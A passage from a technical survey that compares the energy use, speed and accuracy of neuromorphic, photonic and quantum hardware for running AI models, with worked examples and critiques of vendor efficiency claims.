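The figures are for one user and sequences of 500 to 1,000 tokens. The Jetson is a small Nvidia GPU module for robots and other devices. The Loihi 2 system drew about 17 watts, compared with 10 for the Jetson, but it was nearly three times as fast.

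The team presents its Loihi 2 results as preliminary estimates, although according to an appendix it measured power directly on the 24 chips. The figures leave out the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, and the output layer alone would occupy another seven chips. The Jetson models ran at 16 bits per weight, and compressing them would probably have narrowed the gap.

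The model itself is weak. A version quantised for Loihi 2, tested by simulating the chip's arithmetic on a GPU, averaged 39.8% on six multiple-choice tests, against 51.1% for Qwen2-500M. It did about as well as random guessing on two of the tests, ARC-Challenge (23.0%) and WinoGrande (50.1%).

The model also makes little use of sparse firing. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of the original model's multiply-accumulates can be skipped because an activation is zero. The advantage over the Jetson must therefore come mostly from local memory, low precision and the recurrent design. Richter and colleagues retrained the model with a threshold Δ in front of each layer. Activations between −Δ and Δ become zero, and the rest move toward zero by Δ. This removed 80% of the operations on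 the chips and lowered the average score on their tests from 41.9% to 39.7%. They did not run the sparse model on Loihi 2, but project that it would use 0.075 joules per token, which is the earlier 0.405 divided by an expected speed-up of 5.4.

Projections of this kind have been too low before. The Loihi 2 team extrapolated 0.059 joules per token from a run of one block on one chip, but the 24-chip system used 6.9 times as much. Oh and Lee attribute most of the difference to the links between chips, the embedded processors and the connection to the host computer, which together draw about half a watt per chip.

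### Why a larger model on a GPU uses less energy

Chung and colleagues measured 0.151 joules per token for Qwen 3 32B on a B200 GPU with up to 512 requests in a batch. This is little more than a third of the Loihi 2 figure, even though Qwen 3 32B has 86 times as many parameters as the Loihi 2 model and is far more capable. Including the rest of the server would raise the GPU figure to roughly 0.26 joules per token, which is still lower.

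The H100 does so badly in the table because it was almost idle. At 13 tokens per second, each token took about 75 milliseconds, while reading 370 million weights from memory takes about 0.2 milliseconds even at two bytes each. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) attributes a GPU's energy per token to the bytes the chip has to process and the time the token takes. The problem here is the time, which larger batches reduce while also spreading the weight reads over many users.

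With the same ternary model and GPU, the reversal appears as the prompt gets longer. The H100 can process many tokens of a prompt together, much as it would with a batch. With a 500-token prompt, the H100 used 6.1 millijoules per token and Loihi 2 used 3.7. With a 16,000-token prompt, the H100 used 0.9 and Loihi 2 still used 3.7.

Loihi 2 stores its weights beside the neurons, so it doesn't get the same benefit from sharing weight reads. But it also wastes energy with a single user, because each new token has to pass through all 24 blocks before the next can start. One chip works while the other 23 sit idle and draw power. A model with twice as many blocks of the same size would keep twice as many chips on for twice as long, so each token would take about four times the energy. Serving several users at once could in principle keep all the chips busy, as a long prompt does, but each user would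 need a separate recurrent state in the chips' limited memory. The team tested only one user at a time.

### Spiking language models in 2026

Xu and colleagues built some of the largest and most accurate spiking language models. Their version of LLaMA2-7B averaged 66.4% on six question-answering tests, compared with 70.4% for the original and 59.7% for a conventional 4-bit version made with the QuaRot method. Spiking models can therefore be reasonably accurate at this scale, but it is hard to make them both accurate and sparse. When the team reduced the firing rate to 0.10 in one group of layers, which brings T × r down to 0.8, the average fell to 60.4%.

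Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, avoid repeated spikes by encoding a value in the time at which a neuron fires. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters that matched conventional versions on language understanding and commonsense questions, but were clearly worse at predicting the next word. Each layer has to collect spikes over a time window before passing on a result. On a chip with high static power, the energy used during this wait could offset much of the saving from fewer spikes. The paper's energy figure is based on spike counts, not hardware measurements.

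Some models described as spiking hardly use spikes. Oh and Lee examined SpikeGPT, an earlier model with 216 million parameters, and found that spikes drove only about 3 in 100,000 of its synaptic events. Its large layers mostly take ordinary numbers as input. Their simulation gives 3.6 millijoules per token on 16 Loihi 2 chips, about a hundredth of what the real 24-chip system used for a model less than twice as large. The simulator was built to correct optimistic estimates, but it may still underestimate the energy that language models use.

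Other work has improved the energy accounting without closing this gap. *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026) counts memory transfers as well as operations in its energy estimate. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026) reports measured joules per token for a hybrid neuromorphic model, but the measurements come from a ROCK 5T, an ordinary single-board computer.

### NorthPole and the largest systems

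NorthPole is a test of how much local memory can achieve without spikes. Each chip has 224 megabytes of memory, and a running model's weights and key-value cache stay on the chips. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) ran IBM's Granite model with 8 billion parameters on 84 cards in six servers. The quantised model averaged 56.8% on 19 benchmarks, compared with 56.4% for the original. The servers drew 10.0 kilowatts and generated 10,341 tokens per second for 28 users, using about 0.97 joules per token. Each user received a new token every 2.8 milliseconds.

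That is very fast but not especially efficient. Luo and colleagues measured 0.92 joules per token for a whole GPU server running a model more than three times as large and handling about 20 requests at once. The comparison is rough because their requests were different and their GPUs much newer (NorthPole uses a 12-nanometre process). NorthPole's memory limit probably explains part of the result. The model runs through about 81 stages in sequence, but the cards can hold only 28 users' caches at this context length, so nearly two thirds of the stages are idle at any moment.

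A smaller model suits NorthPole better. Sixteen NorthPole cards running a 3-billion-parameter model generated 28,356 tokens per second while drawing 672 watts, or 0.024 joules per token excluding the server. In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Modha (2024) reports 72.7 times better energy efficiency than a 4-nanometre GPU. That ratio applies only at low latency, where a GPU cannot use large batches.

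The largest spiking machines have more than a billion neurons. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Hala Point, which Intel deployed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. China's Darwin Monkey has more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses on 960 chips, and draws about 2,000 watts. These figures don't show how efficient the machines are, because that also depends on the task, speed and accuracy. One Loihi 2 chip has room for 120 million synapses, so a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 580 chips even if each weight took only one synapse.

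### Single users, sensors and robots

Many defenders of neuromorphic chips would accept most of this but argue that a busy data centre is the wrong place to judge them. Katti and colleagues themselves think these chips are unlikely to run alongside GPUs in server racks soon. They recommend using them in robots, mobile devices and sensors, where a GPU has no other requests to batch and an answer is useful only if it comes quickly.

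The Loihi 2 results partly support this reply. With a 500-token prompt, Loihi 2 produced its first token after 99 milliseconds, compared with 659 milliseconds for the Jetson running Alireo. On 16,000-token sequences, energy per token rose to about 1.2 joules on the Jetson but stayed at 0.405 joules on Loihi 2. However, energy per token stayed steady on Loihi 2 because of the recurrent model, which was just as steady on the H100.

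The case for neuromorphic chips is stronger in sensing, where inactivity is common. An event camera sends a signal only from pixels whose brightness has changed, so a still scene produces almost no data. Xu and colleagues cite Speck, a chip that combines such a camera with a spiking processor. Its static power is about 0.42 milliwatts, and it uses 0.7 to 15 milliwatts on typical vision tasks. Katti and colleagues cite an insect-sized drone that used Intel's Loihi chip for everything from vision to control.

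In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (July 2026), Nourse and Quinn built a small spiking network that generates rhythmic movement patterns for robots. A simulation of 150 steps used 0.3 to 0.8 millijoules on SpiNNaker2, 2.1 to 2.6 joules on a desktop processor and 15 to 18 joules on a GPU. However, the networks had at most 512 neurons in their main population, far too few to use a GPU fully, and the code was not optimised for each device. SpiNNaker2 also used 10 to 100 times as much energy as the other two machines to load the network and read out the results, and this overhead dominated its energy use in such short runs.

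A robot could load its network once and run it for hours, so Nourse and Quinn expect the advantage to return in sustained use. Their setup could not yet test this because the software did not let these neurons respond to new inputs during a run. Every input spike had to be in the chip's memory beforehand, which left room for a main population of only 35 neurons in runs of 5,000 steps.

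## Photonic processors

Neuromorphic chips are designed to save energy by moving less data. Photonic processors reduce the energy needed for the multiplication itself, but most of their energy goes into converting digital numbers to light and back, and into the electronics around the optical core.

### How light multiplies a vector by a matrix

Chen, Najafi and colleagues (2026), in *Light-Bound Transformers*, describe a typical design based on microring resonators. A microring is a tiny loop of waveguide that draws off light of one wavelength from the waveguide beside it. Tuning the ring changes how much of that light it removes, so a ring can act as an adjustable weight. The multiplication takes five steps:

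1. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns each input number into an electrical signal, which sets the brightness of a small laser. Each input has its own wavelength.
2. The wavelengths travel together, and every output gets a copy of the combined beam on its own waveguide arm.
3. Each arm has a ring for every wavelength, and each ring passes a fraction of its own wavelength equal to the weight.
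4. A photodetector at the end of the arm produces a current proportional to the total light, which adds up the products.
5. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns the current back into a number, and electronics applies the nonlinear function.

Brightness can't be negative, so Chen and colleagues use two rings for each weight w between −1 and 1. One passes (1 + w)/2 of the light, the other passes (1 − w)/2, and a pair of detectors subtracts the second total from the first. For example, if the inputs are 3 and 2 and the weights are 2 and −1, the weighted sum is 4. Dividing the inputs and weights by 3 gives inputs of 1 and 2/3 and weights of 2/3 and −1/3. The first rings pass 5/6 and 1/3 of the light, for a total of 19/18. The second rings pass 1/6 and 2/3, for a total of 11/18. The difference is 4/9, and multiplying by 9 to undo the scaling gives 4.

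Other processors use Mach–Zehnder interferometers, which split a beam in two, delay one half slightly and recombine them. The delay determines how much light leaves by each of two exits. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1994 algorithm that breaks any unitary matrix down into a mesh of these two-beam steps. Most weight matrices aren't unitary, but any matrix is the product of two unitary matrices with a simple scaling step between them, so two meshes with adjustable attenuators between them can implement it. According to *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026), the meshes are flexible but take up a lot of space, while rings are compact but sensitive to temperature. In the experiments that Xiang and colleagues review, the precision of ring weights rose from about 5 bits in 2017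 to 9 bits in 2022.

A photonic chip holds only a small matrix. The core that Chen and colleagues modelled has 32 wavelengths and 64 arms. It processes a larger matrix one block at a time, and electronic circuits add the partial results.

### Energy per multiply-accumulate

A matrix with N inputs and M outputs takes N × M MACs for each input vector. The chip makes only N input conversions, because each encoded beam serves all M outputs. It makes only M output conversions, because each detector adds up N products before the ADC reads the total. It also has to set N × M weights, and it can spread that cost over the R vectors it processes before changing them. Dividing the total energy by the number of MACs gives

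$$E_{\text{MAC}} = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{M} + \frac{E_{\text{out}}}{N} + \frac{E_{\text{weight}}}{R} + E_{\text{light}}$$

Tomich, Zhong and Englund (2025), in *LightCode*, a simulator of systems that combine GPUs with photonic chips, assume 10 picojoules for each DAC conversion and 3.17 for each ADC conversion. With those values, the first two terms come to:

| Inputs × outputs | Converter energy per MAC |
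|---|---|
| 9 × 3 | 3.7 pJ |
| 64 × 64 | 0.21 pJ |
| 128 × 128 | 0.10 pJ |
| 512 × 512 | 0.026 pJ |
| 10,000 × 10,000 | 0.0013 pJ |

Nvidia's B200 has a nameplate figure of 0.89 picojoules per MAC. On paper, a 64 × 64 optical core uses less energy than that, provided its weights stay in place, but in a large model they usually can't. A processor with four 128 × 128 cores holds 65,536 weights, and it would have to replace them all about 490,000 times to pass one token through a model with 32 billion weights. R is then the batch size. With one user, each weight needs its own 10-picojoule conversion for a single MAC, more than ten times the B200's figure.

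Patel and Singh point out that there is no practical optical memory, so weights and key-value caches stay in electronic memory, which would limit even a perfect optical multiplier. When an A100 serves a single user, arithmetic takes less than 1% of the energy spent on each weight, so multiplying with no energy at all would barely reduce that energy.

Keeping weights in place can also use a lot of energy. Many photonic chips set a weight by heating a short stretch of waveguide, and the heater draws power for as long as the chip holds the weight. The number of heaters grows as fast as the number of MACs, so a larger matrix doesn't reduce the heating energy per MAC. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) estimates that heating limits how much efficiency thermally tuned chips gain from size. Chips that set their weights with an electric field scale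 better.

### What precision costs in photons

Photons arrive at random. If a detector should receive n photons on average, the actual count typically varies by about √n, so the signal is n/√n = √n times the noise. Telling 2^b levels apart takes a signal roughly 2^b times the noise, so a b-bit output needs about

$$n \approx 2^{2b}\ \text{photons}, \qquad E \approx 2^{2b} \times \frac{hc}{\lambda}$$

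where h is Planck's constant, c the speed of light and λ the wavelength. A photon at 1.55 micrometres, a standard wavelength in telecommunications, has 1.28 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

| Output precision | Detected photons | Light energy per output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 256 | 0.03 fJ |
| 8 bits | 65,536 | 8.4 fJ |
| 12 bits | 17 million | 2.1 pJ |
| 16 bits | 4.3 billion | 0.55 nJ |

Each extra bit of output precision quadruples the light required. That light is divided among all N inputs, so with 1,000 inputs an 8-bit output needs only about 65 photons per MAC. At 16 bits, the same core would need 0.55 picojoules of detected light per MAC, already more than half the energy a B200 uses. The laser has to draw considerably more energy than reaches the detector, because lasers are inefficient and every component loses some light.

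At 8 bits, photon noise is a minor problem. The light for one output has less than 1/300 of the energy of one ADC conversion, and other sources of noise dominate first. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of this other noise on a rack-mounted prototype with nine inputs and three outputs. Results from a single pass were off by 19.4% on average. Averaging four passes reduced the error to 10.9%, close to the halving expected from random noise, which the team attributes largely to sources such as its amplifiers. One more bit of precision therefore takes about four times the work, as it does with photon noise. More averaging stopped helping at an error of around 3%, mostly because the weights were slightly wrong.

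### Lightmatter's processor

The best-known photonic AI processor comes from Lightmatter, a Californian company that described it in *Nature* in April 2025. One package contains six chips with about a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, it performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. That gives

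$$\frac{79.6\ \text{J/s}}{65.5\times10^{12}\ \text{operations/s}} \approx 1.2\times10^{-12}\ \text{J}$$

or 1.2 picojoules per operation and 2.4 per MAC. This is 2.7 times the B200's nameplate figure of 0.44 picojoules per operation, and 1.7 times the H100's 0.71.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Lightmatter, because its control chips use a 12-nanometre process and the H100 uses a 5-nanometre one. Newer electronics would probably narrow the gap. The difference in number formats, however, favours Lightmatter. Its 16-bit format, adaptive block floating point, gives each block of numbers a single scale, set by the largest, and the chip handles each number at the limited precision of its converters. A GPU's BF16 format gives every number its own exponent. Lightmatter's chip should arguably be compared with a GPU's 8-bit arithmetic instead. Nvidia's advertised 8-bit speed for the H200, which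 Meyer and colleagues cite, implies about 0.35 picojoules per operation without the allowance for sparsity, less than a third of Lightmatter's figure.

The processor's energy use per MAC is also 24 times higher than the 0.10 picojoules that the converter formula gives for its four 128 × 128 cores. Light makes up only 2% of the power. The rest probably goes to the converters, amplifiers, digital logic, on-chip memory and the circuits that keep a million temperature-sensitive components stable. Dumé reported in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (2025) that the team thinks the design could grow to 512 × 512 on a single chip, which would spread some of this energy use over more MACs.

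Accuracy is the stronger result. The processor ran ResNet (an image classifier), BERT (an early language model) and a program that plays Atari games, none of them retrained for the hardware. Liu and colleagues report that ResNet-18 kept 97.8% of its 32-bit accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The processor also generated literary text and classified film reviews. The models are small by current standards.

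Part of the accuracy comes from amplifying the analog signal before the ADC reads it. For example, an ADC that registers only whole units would read a result of 0.4 as 0. If the chip first amplifies the signal fourfold, the ADC reads 1.6 as 2, and dividing by 4 gives 0.5. But amplification may push large results beyond the ADC's range, so the gain has to suit the model.

### Lightelligence and the case for low latency

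Lightelligence, which published in the same issue of *Nature*, built PACE, a processor designed for speed, with a 64 × 64 optical matrix and more than 16,000 photonic components. The matrix multiplies a vector of binary inputs, each represented by light or dark. Electronic circuits then compare each output with a threshold to produce a new binary vector, and the cycle repeats until the values settle.

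This loop suits Ising problems, in which many linked variables must each take one of two values so as to minimise a quantity that depends on them all. An example is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. By adjusting the laser and amplifiers, PACE uses its own noise to keep the search from getting stuck on a poor answer. Liu and colleagues, who work for the company, report 3 nanoseconds per cycle and say PACE solves such problems about a hundred times faster than commercial GPUs. Dumé reports 5 nanoseconds and a 500-fold advantage, but 5 nanoseconds allows only one full 3-nanosecond cycle, so it probably isn't the time for a complete solution.

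PACE shows an advantage of optics, since light completes a matrix product in one pass, while a GPU needs many clock cycles. Language models benefit less because a 64 × 64 matrix is a tiny part of one layer, and the delay between tokens depends mostly on fetching weights from memory.

### Does the advantage grow with model size?

Much of the optimism about photonic language models goes back to *Optical Transformers* by Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023). Their argument follows from the energy formula. Larger models have wider layers, so N and M are larger and the energy of each conversion is spread over more MACs. The light per MAC should fall as well, since the number of photons needed per output stays about the same.

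The team tested this partly in the laboratory, running sampled dot products on an optical bench with weights from a small transformer. A display encoded the inputs and a light modulator applied the weights. The team then put the measured errors into a simulation of whole models between 192 and 1,536 numbers wide. The simulated models predicted text nearly as well as 8-bit digital versions, and the number of photons needed per MAC was almost inversely proportional to width.

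The energy advantages are extrapolations. The team estimated that a hypothetical optical computer would use about as much energy as a GPU for small models, about 140 times less than an A100 for a model with 530 billion parameters, and about 8,500 times less for an imagined model with 4 quadrillion parameters. The estimates assume that the GPU uses 0.3 picojoules per MAC, which is, if anything, too low.

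The assumed hardware is far beyond anything yet built. To gain a factor of 100, each optical core would need to multiply a vector by a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix every 0.1 nanoseconds. Each core would use about 1,500 times as many weights as Lightmatter's whole processor holds and run 20 times as fast. Anderson and colleagues call it an open challenge to make a single system that is large, fast and efficient enough.

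Their estimate also assumes that every weight stays in place permanently and takes 5.6 microwatts to maintain. For 530 billion weights, this comes to about 3 megawatts, regardless of how many people are using the machine. At 0.3 picojoules per MAC, a GPU would spend 0.16 joules per token on arithmetic. The optical machine would have to process almost 19 million tokens per second before its maintenance energy alone fell below that per token. Phase-change materials, which keep a setting without power, could eliminate this power use, but Liu and colleagues say they still switch too slowly and wear out too soon. Attention is also difficult because it multiplies activations by other activations, and both change constantly.

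Later work has not properly tested the claim that the photonic advantage grows with width. Tomich and colleagues simulated GPT-2 Small and Llama-7B reading prompts, and their energy totals were close to the earlier estimates for models of similar size. Moving the matrix products to a photonic chip saved at most 50% of the energy, with the longest prompts, and did not make the models faster. But the simulation assumed a fixed energy per MAC, 0.07 picojoules for the GPU and 0.04 for the photonic core, so it could show little of an advantage that grows with width. It also ignored noise, drift and calibration, and covered only prompts, where many tokens share each weight, rather than the harder case of generating text for a single user. The scaling argument is sound as physics, but nobody seems to have demonstrated it on hardware with a large model.

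### Designs and tests in 2026

More recent designs still use much of their energy for conversion. When Chen and colleagues modelled their ring-based chip running vision transformers, which process images, the ADCs used more energy than any other part, while tuning the rings took less than 5%. *What is next for LLMs?*, a review of photonic chips for language models, reports that converters occupy more than half the chip in some designs.

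The GPU comparison in *Light-Bound Transformers* is hard to trust. One chart shows the photonic design processing 117 times as many images per joule as an A100, but a table shows only a four- to sevenfold energy advantage. The same table lists the A100 as taking 10.5 milliseconds and 263 microjoules to process an image with the smallest model. That implies an average power of 25 milliwatts, but a real A100 draws hundreds of watts under load. The paper's tenfold adjustment to the GPU's times doesn't explain the difference, so the units are probably wrong.

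Meyer and colleagues' prototype recognised handwritten digits with 98.1% accuracy and classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 72.0%. Its small core would be inefficient, using about 46 picojoules per operation at a projected 2.5 watts, some 130 times as much as an H200 doing 8-bit arithmetic. The team expects efficiency to improve with size, because the number of converters grows with n and the number of MACs with n². Changing all the weights takes 62 milliseconds, long enough to process 62 million vectors. The team attributes most of this delay to the control electronics, but the system is currently useful only for weights that rarely change.

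Lower operating energy may also matter less than it seems. *Green Light* (2026), which models six photonic designs for running transformers on local devices, finds that manufacturing the chips accounts for more carbon per inference than operating them.

Q.ANT, a Stuttgart company that sells lithium niobate processors, makes the boldest claims. Its press release *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026) advertises up to 90 times lower power consumption per workload. The only measured energy result in the release is a sixfold reduction at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, which compares Q.ANT's second-generation processors with its first generation, not with a GPU. In a submission to a German ministry, Q.ANT claims up to 50 times the performance of current GPUs at 30 times the energy efficiency. All About Circuits traces an earlier 30-fold claim to the company's own tests.

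A June 2026 press release, published by Photonics Online as *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware*, describes the factor of 30 as a target "at the photonic circuit level". This is the narrowest accounting boundary, and an advantage there could easily disappear once converters, memory and the host computer are included. The release also reports that the second-generation processor ran an image-generating diffusion model and a forecasting model called TiRex. These runs are good evidence that the hardware can handle varied workloads, but they provide little evidence about its energy use.

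Independent tests have begun. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Turbo Computing with Light Saves Time and Energy* (2026) reports that a test system with Q.ANT processors has started operating and that the institute's researchers plan to find out which applications suit it. *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology* (Photonics Online) reports that the UK research agency ARIA will deploy optical hardware from another company, Lumai. There is still no wall-socket power measurement comparing a photonic processor with a current GPU running the same model at the same accuracy.

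### Why companies turned to optical links

In a foreword introducing its own processor, Lightmatter said that the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips and that it is fully committed to solving it. Its main product is now Passage, which carries data between chips as light. According to Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next*, the company had $850 million in funding and a $4.4 billion valuation in 2024, and showed four racks of production hardware in 2025. Patel and Singh see the same pattern at Celestial AI, which is developing optical connections between processors and memory, and at Ayar Labs, which makes optical connections for chips and is backed by Nvidia, AMD and Intel.

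The photon calculation helps explain this. An analog processor has to encode an entire number in the brightness of one beam, so 16 bits of precision takes billions of photons. A link can send the same number as 16 pulses, each either on or off. A detector can in principle distinguish on from off with a few dozen photons, so the light needed grows in proportion to the number of bits instead of quadrupling with each additional bit. Small errors in brightness don't matter because the receiver only has to distinguish two levels.

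Links are also easier to sell because operators can keep their GPUs, software and number formats, and because links reduce an existing cost of large models.

Some researchers are looking for narrower uses of optical computing. *PRISM* (2026) proposes using light to search a long key-value cache. An optical core would compare the current query with summaries of all the cache's blocks at once, so the GPU could fetch only the most relevant ones. Even in this narrower use, setting the optical weights takes most of the energy.

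Photonic quantum computing companies are moving into the same market. In October 2026, Downing reported in *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* that PsiQuantum had built a laboratory prototype of a switch for networks of GPUs. The prototype has eight ports, compared with 136 on the mirror-based switches that Google uses. PsiQuantum is developing larger versions.

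## Quantum computers

Neuromorphic and photonic chips do the same arithmetic as a GPU by different physical means. A quantum computer uses different basic operations, which make the calculation much shorter for a few problems. It is much less clear that any of those problems matter for AI.

### A worked example with two qubits

Two ordinary bits are in one of four states: 00, 01, 10 or 11. Two qubits can be in a superposition of these states, with an amplitude for each. The square of an amplitude's size is the probability that a measurement returns that state. Amplitudes can be negative, so contributions to the same state can cancel or reinforce each other, which physicists call interference.

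Suppose a program f returns 1 for just one of the four inputs, 10, and 0 for the others. The task is to find that input. Lov Grover's search algorithm from 1996 does it as follows:

| Step | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start with equal amplitudes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2. Run f once, flipping the sign where f = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3. Replace each amplitude by half the sum of all four, minus itself | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

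After step 2 the amplitudes add up to 1, so half the sum is 1/2. Step 3 turns each 1/2 into 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 and turns −1/2 into 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. A measurement now always returns 10. An ordinary program would have to run f 2.25 times on average and three times at most.

After step 2, each state still has a probability of 1/4, so a measurement at that point is no better than a guess. The common claim that a quantum computer tries all answers at once describes this step at best. A quantum computer has an advantage only when someone finds a way to make the amplitudes interfere so that the right answer becomes likely, a point Hagar also makes in *Quantum Computers Could Revolutionize AI*, a critical commentary from 2026. For most problems, nobody knows how to do this.

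The gain, when it exists, is also limited. With 20 qubits and about a million possible inputs, Grover's algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3 about 800 times, while an ordinary search takes about 524,000 tries on average. A machine that really tested every input at once and reported the answer would need only one try.

### Speed, memory and energy

A quantum computer has a speed advantage if it finishes sooner than the best classical (non-quantum) machine. It has a memory advantage if it solves a problem with fewer qubits than the number of bits any classical machine would need, even if it takes just as long. It has an energy advantage if it uses fewer joules to get the same answer. If a quantum computer draws 25 kilowatts (an illustrative assumption) and competes with one 1-kilowatt B200 GPU, it has to be more than 25 times as fast to save energy.

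Proven speed advantages are rare in practice. In a Google review, *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026) name code-breaking and the simulation of quantum systems among the few applications that researchers have worked out nearly to deployment. They add that theoretical speed-ups often shrink when researchers count all the resources a real problem requires.

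### Getting data in and results out

The best-known quantum algorithm for data processing is HHL, named after Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, who published it in 2009. It solves a system of N linear equations in a number of steps that grows with log N, provided the equations meet certain conditions. For a million equations, log₂ N is about 20. But if the equations come from recorded data, the computer first has to read at least a million numbers, which takes at least a million steps.

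One proposed solution is quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would store the data and let a program look up many entries in superposition. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) points out that QRAM needs a great deal of ordinary control hardware, which could often solve the original problem directly.

Reading out results is also hard. HHL delivers its solution as amplitudes, and Holevo's bound rules out extracting more than one bit per qubit. According to *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026), reading out all d amplitudes with error ε takes at least about d/ε² copies of the state, each from a new run. For a network with a million weights and an error of 0.01, that is 10 billion runs. Quantum algorithms therefore suit questions with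 short answers, such as whether a film review is positive.

### Classical algorithms that caught up

Several quantum machine-learning algorithms once seemed exponentially faster than any classical algorithm. In 2019 Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm for recommendation systems that nearly matched one of them. This approach, called dequantization, has since produced similar results for other problems.

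The quantum algorithms assumed that the data already sat in a structure from which the machine could quickly prepare a quantum state. Tang noticed that the same structure also lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, with larger entries more likely. Such samples are surprisingly powerful. To estimate the inner product of two vectors x and y, for example, a program picks position i with probability xᵢ²/‖x‖², computes ‖x‖² × yᵢ/xᵢ, and averages the results. With x = (3, 4) and y = (2, 1), ‖x‖² is 25, and the expected value is

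$$\frac{9}{25}\times 25\times\frac{2}{3} + \frac{16}{25}\times 25\times\frac{1}{4} = 6 + 4 = 10$$

which is the exact inner product, 3 × 2 + 4 × 1. The number of samples needed depends on the precision relative to the lengths of the two vectors and not on how many entries they have. A vector with a billion entries takes no more samples than one with a thousand.

Dequantization doesn't work for every problem, and some smaller quantum speed-ups remain after it. Still, it means a comparison is fair only if both machines get the same access to the data. A speed-up over the best known classical algorithm may also disappear later, unless someone has proved that no classical algorithm can do better.

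### Error correction and the machines of 2026

Qubits make errors far more often than transistors do. *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (Danaci, Patel and colleagues, 2026) models three devices with settings meant to be realistic for near-term hardware, and assumes that an operation on two qubits goes wrong between 0.1% and 1% of the time. A program with 1,000 such operations has a 37% chance of running without an error at the lower rate, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance at the higher rate. Tomašev and colleagues write that large applications may need trillions of operations.

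Error correction spreads one logical qubit over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly measures some of the physical qubits in a way that reveals errors but not the stored data, and an ordinary program called a decoder works out the corrections. In the surface code, the most studied scheme, a logical qubit requires 2d² − 1 physical qubits, where d is the code distance. A larger distance protects against more simultaneous errors.

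At a physical error rate of 0.1%, a common rule of thumb puts the logical error rate at roughly 10^(−(d+3)/2) per round of correction, where d is the code distance. Reaching one error in a trillion rounds takes a distance of 21, or 881 physical qubits per logical qubit. Sixty logical qubits would need about 53,000 physical ones, plus more for moving data around and for preparing the special states that some operations use up. Hagar says hundreds of thousands, without giving a source. That figure seems high but possible for hardware with worse error rates.

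Hagar also mentions that Google demonstrated a single logical qubit at distance 7 on its Willow chip in December 2024. By the formula, that takes 97 physical qubits. In July 2026, Tomašev and colleagues described the field as well on its way to early fault tolerance, when machines can run modest programs on error-corrected qubits. Newer codes might speed up progress, since some need far fewer physical qubits than the surface code, but they require connections between distant qubits that are hard to build.

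### A proof about memory

The strongest theoretical result for AI-like tasks came in April 2026, when Zhao and colleagues proved an exponential memory advantage for learning from ordinary data. One of their tasks is to classify items, such as film reviews, as positive or negative. The data are N labelled items, each described by D features, such as how often each word occurs. The machine receives the samples one at a time in random order and has to predict the label of a new item according to a standard linear rule.

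They proved that a quantum computer can do this with a number of samples roughly proportional to N and a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log D. A classical machine with memory below about D^0.99 cannot do it from the same number of samples, however long it computes, and the same holds for any constant exponent below 1. They proved similar results for solving linear equations and for finding the main direction of variation in a dataset. If the data change over time while the rule stays the same, a classical machine with too little memory needs vastly more samples.

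The proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture about which problems are hard, which is unusual in this field, but the data must meet certain conditions. Each item must have few non-zero features, the equations behind the classifier must be numerically well behaved, a linear rule must fit the labels at least moderately well, and the new item must not lie too close to the boundary between the classes. The classical limit is a worst-case result based on specially constructed datasets. The quantum algorithm works on any data that meet the conditions, but a classical program might do well with little memory on real datasets.

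The method, quantum oracle sketching, avoids QRAM by gradually building up the sign flip in step 2 of the two-qubit example. Suppose the machine doesn't have the program f and receives only random examples of inputs with their outputs. Each time an example has output 1, the machine rotates the phase of that input's amplitude by a small angle, πN/M, where N is the number of possible inputs and M the number of examples. It then discards the example. With 4 inputs and 400 examples, the angle is π/100. Input 10 turns up about 100 times, so its total rotation is about π, and a rotation by π changes the amplitude's sign.

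Input 10 might turn up 91 or 109 times, so the sign flip is only approximate. Zhao and colleagues proved that the error shrinks in proportion to N/M. An algorithm that uses the flip Q times needs fresh examples each time, and each flip must also be Q times as accurate, so the number of examples grows with Q². They also proved that no method can avoid this quadratic growth. Once the machine can make such flips, it runs a known quantum algorithm to produce a state whose amplitudes encode the classifier, then measures that state's overlap with the new item.

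The argument for the classical limit is about what a small memory can carry forward. In the hard datasets, each useful piece of information is scattered over blocks of N samples. A machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one block to the next, so after M samples it has collected at most about S × M/N bits. If the task requires Q_C bits, S must be at least about N × Q_C/M. The quantum machine uses about N × Q² samples, and with that many a classical machine needs

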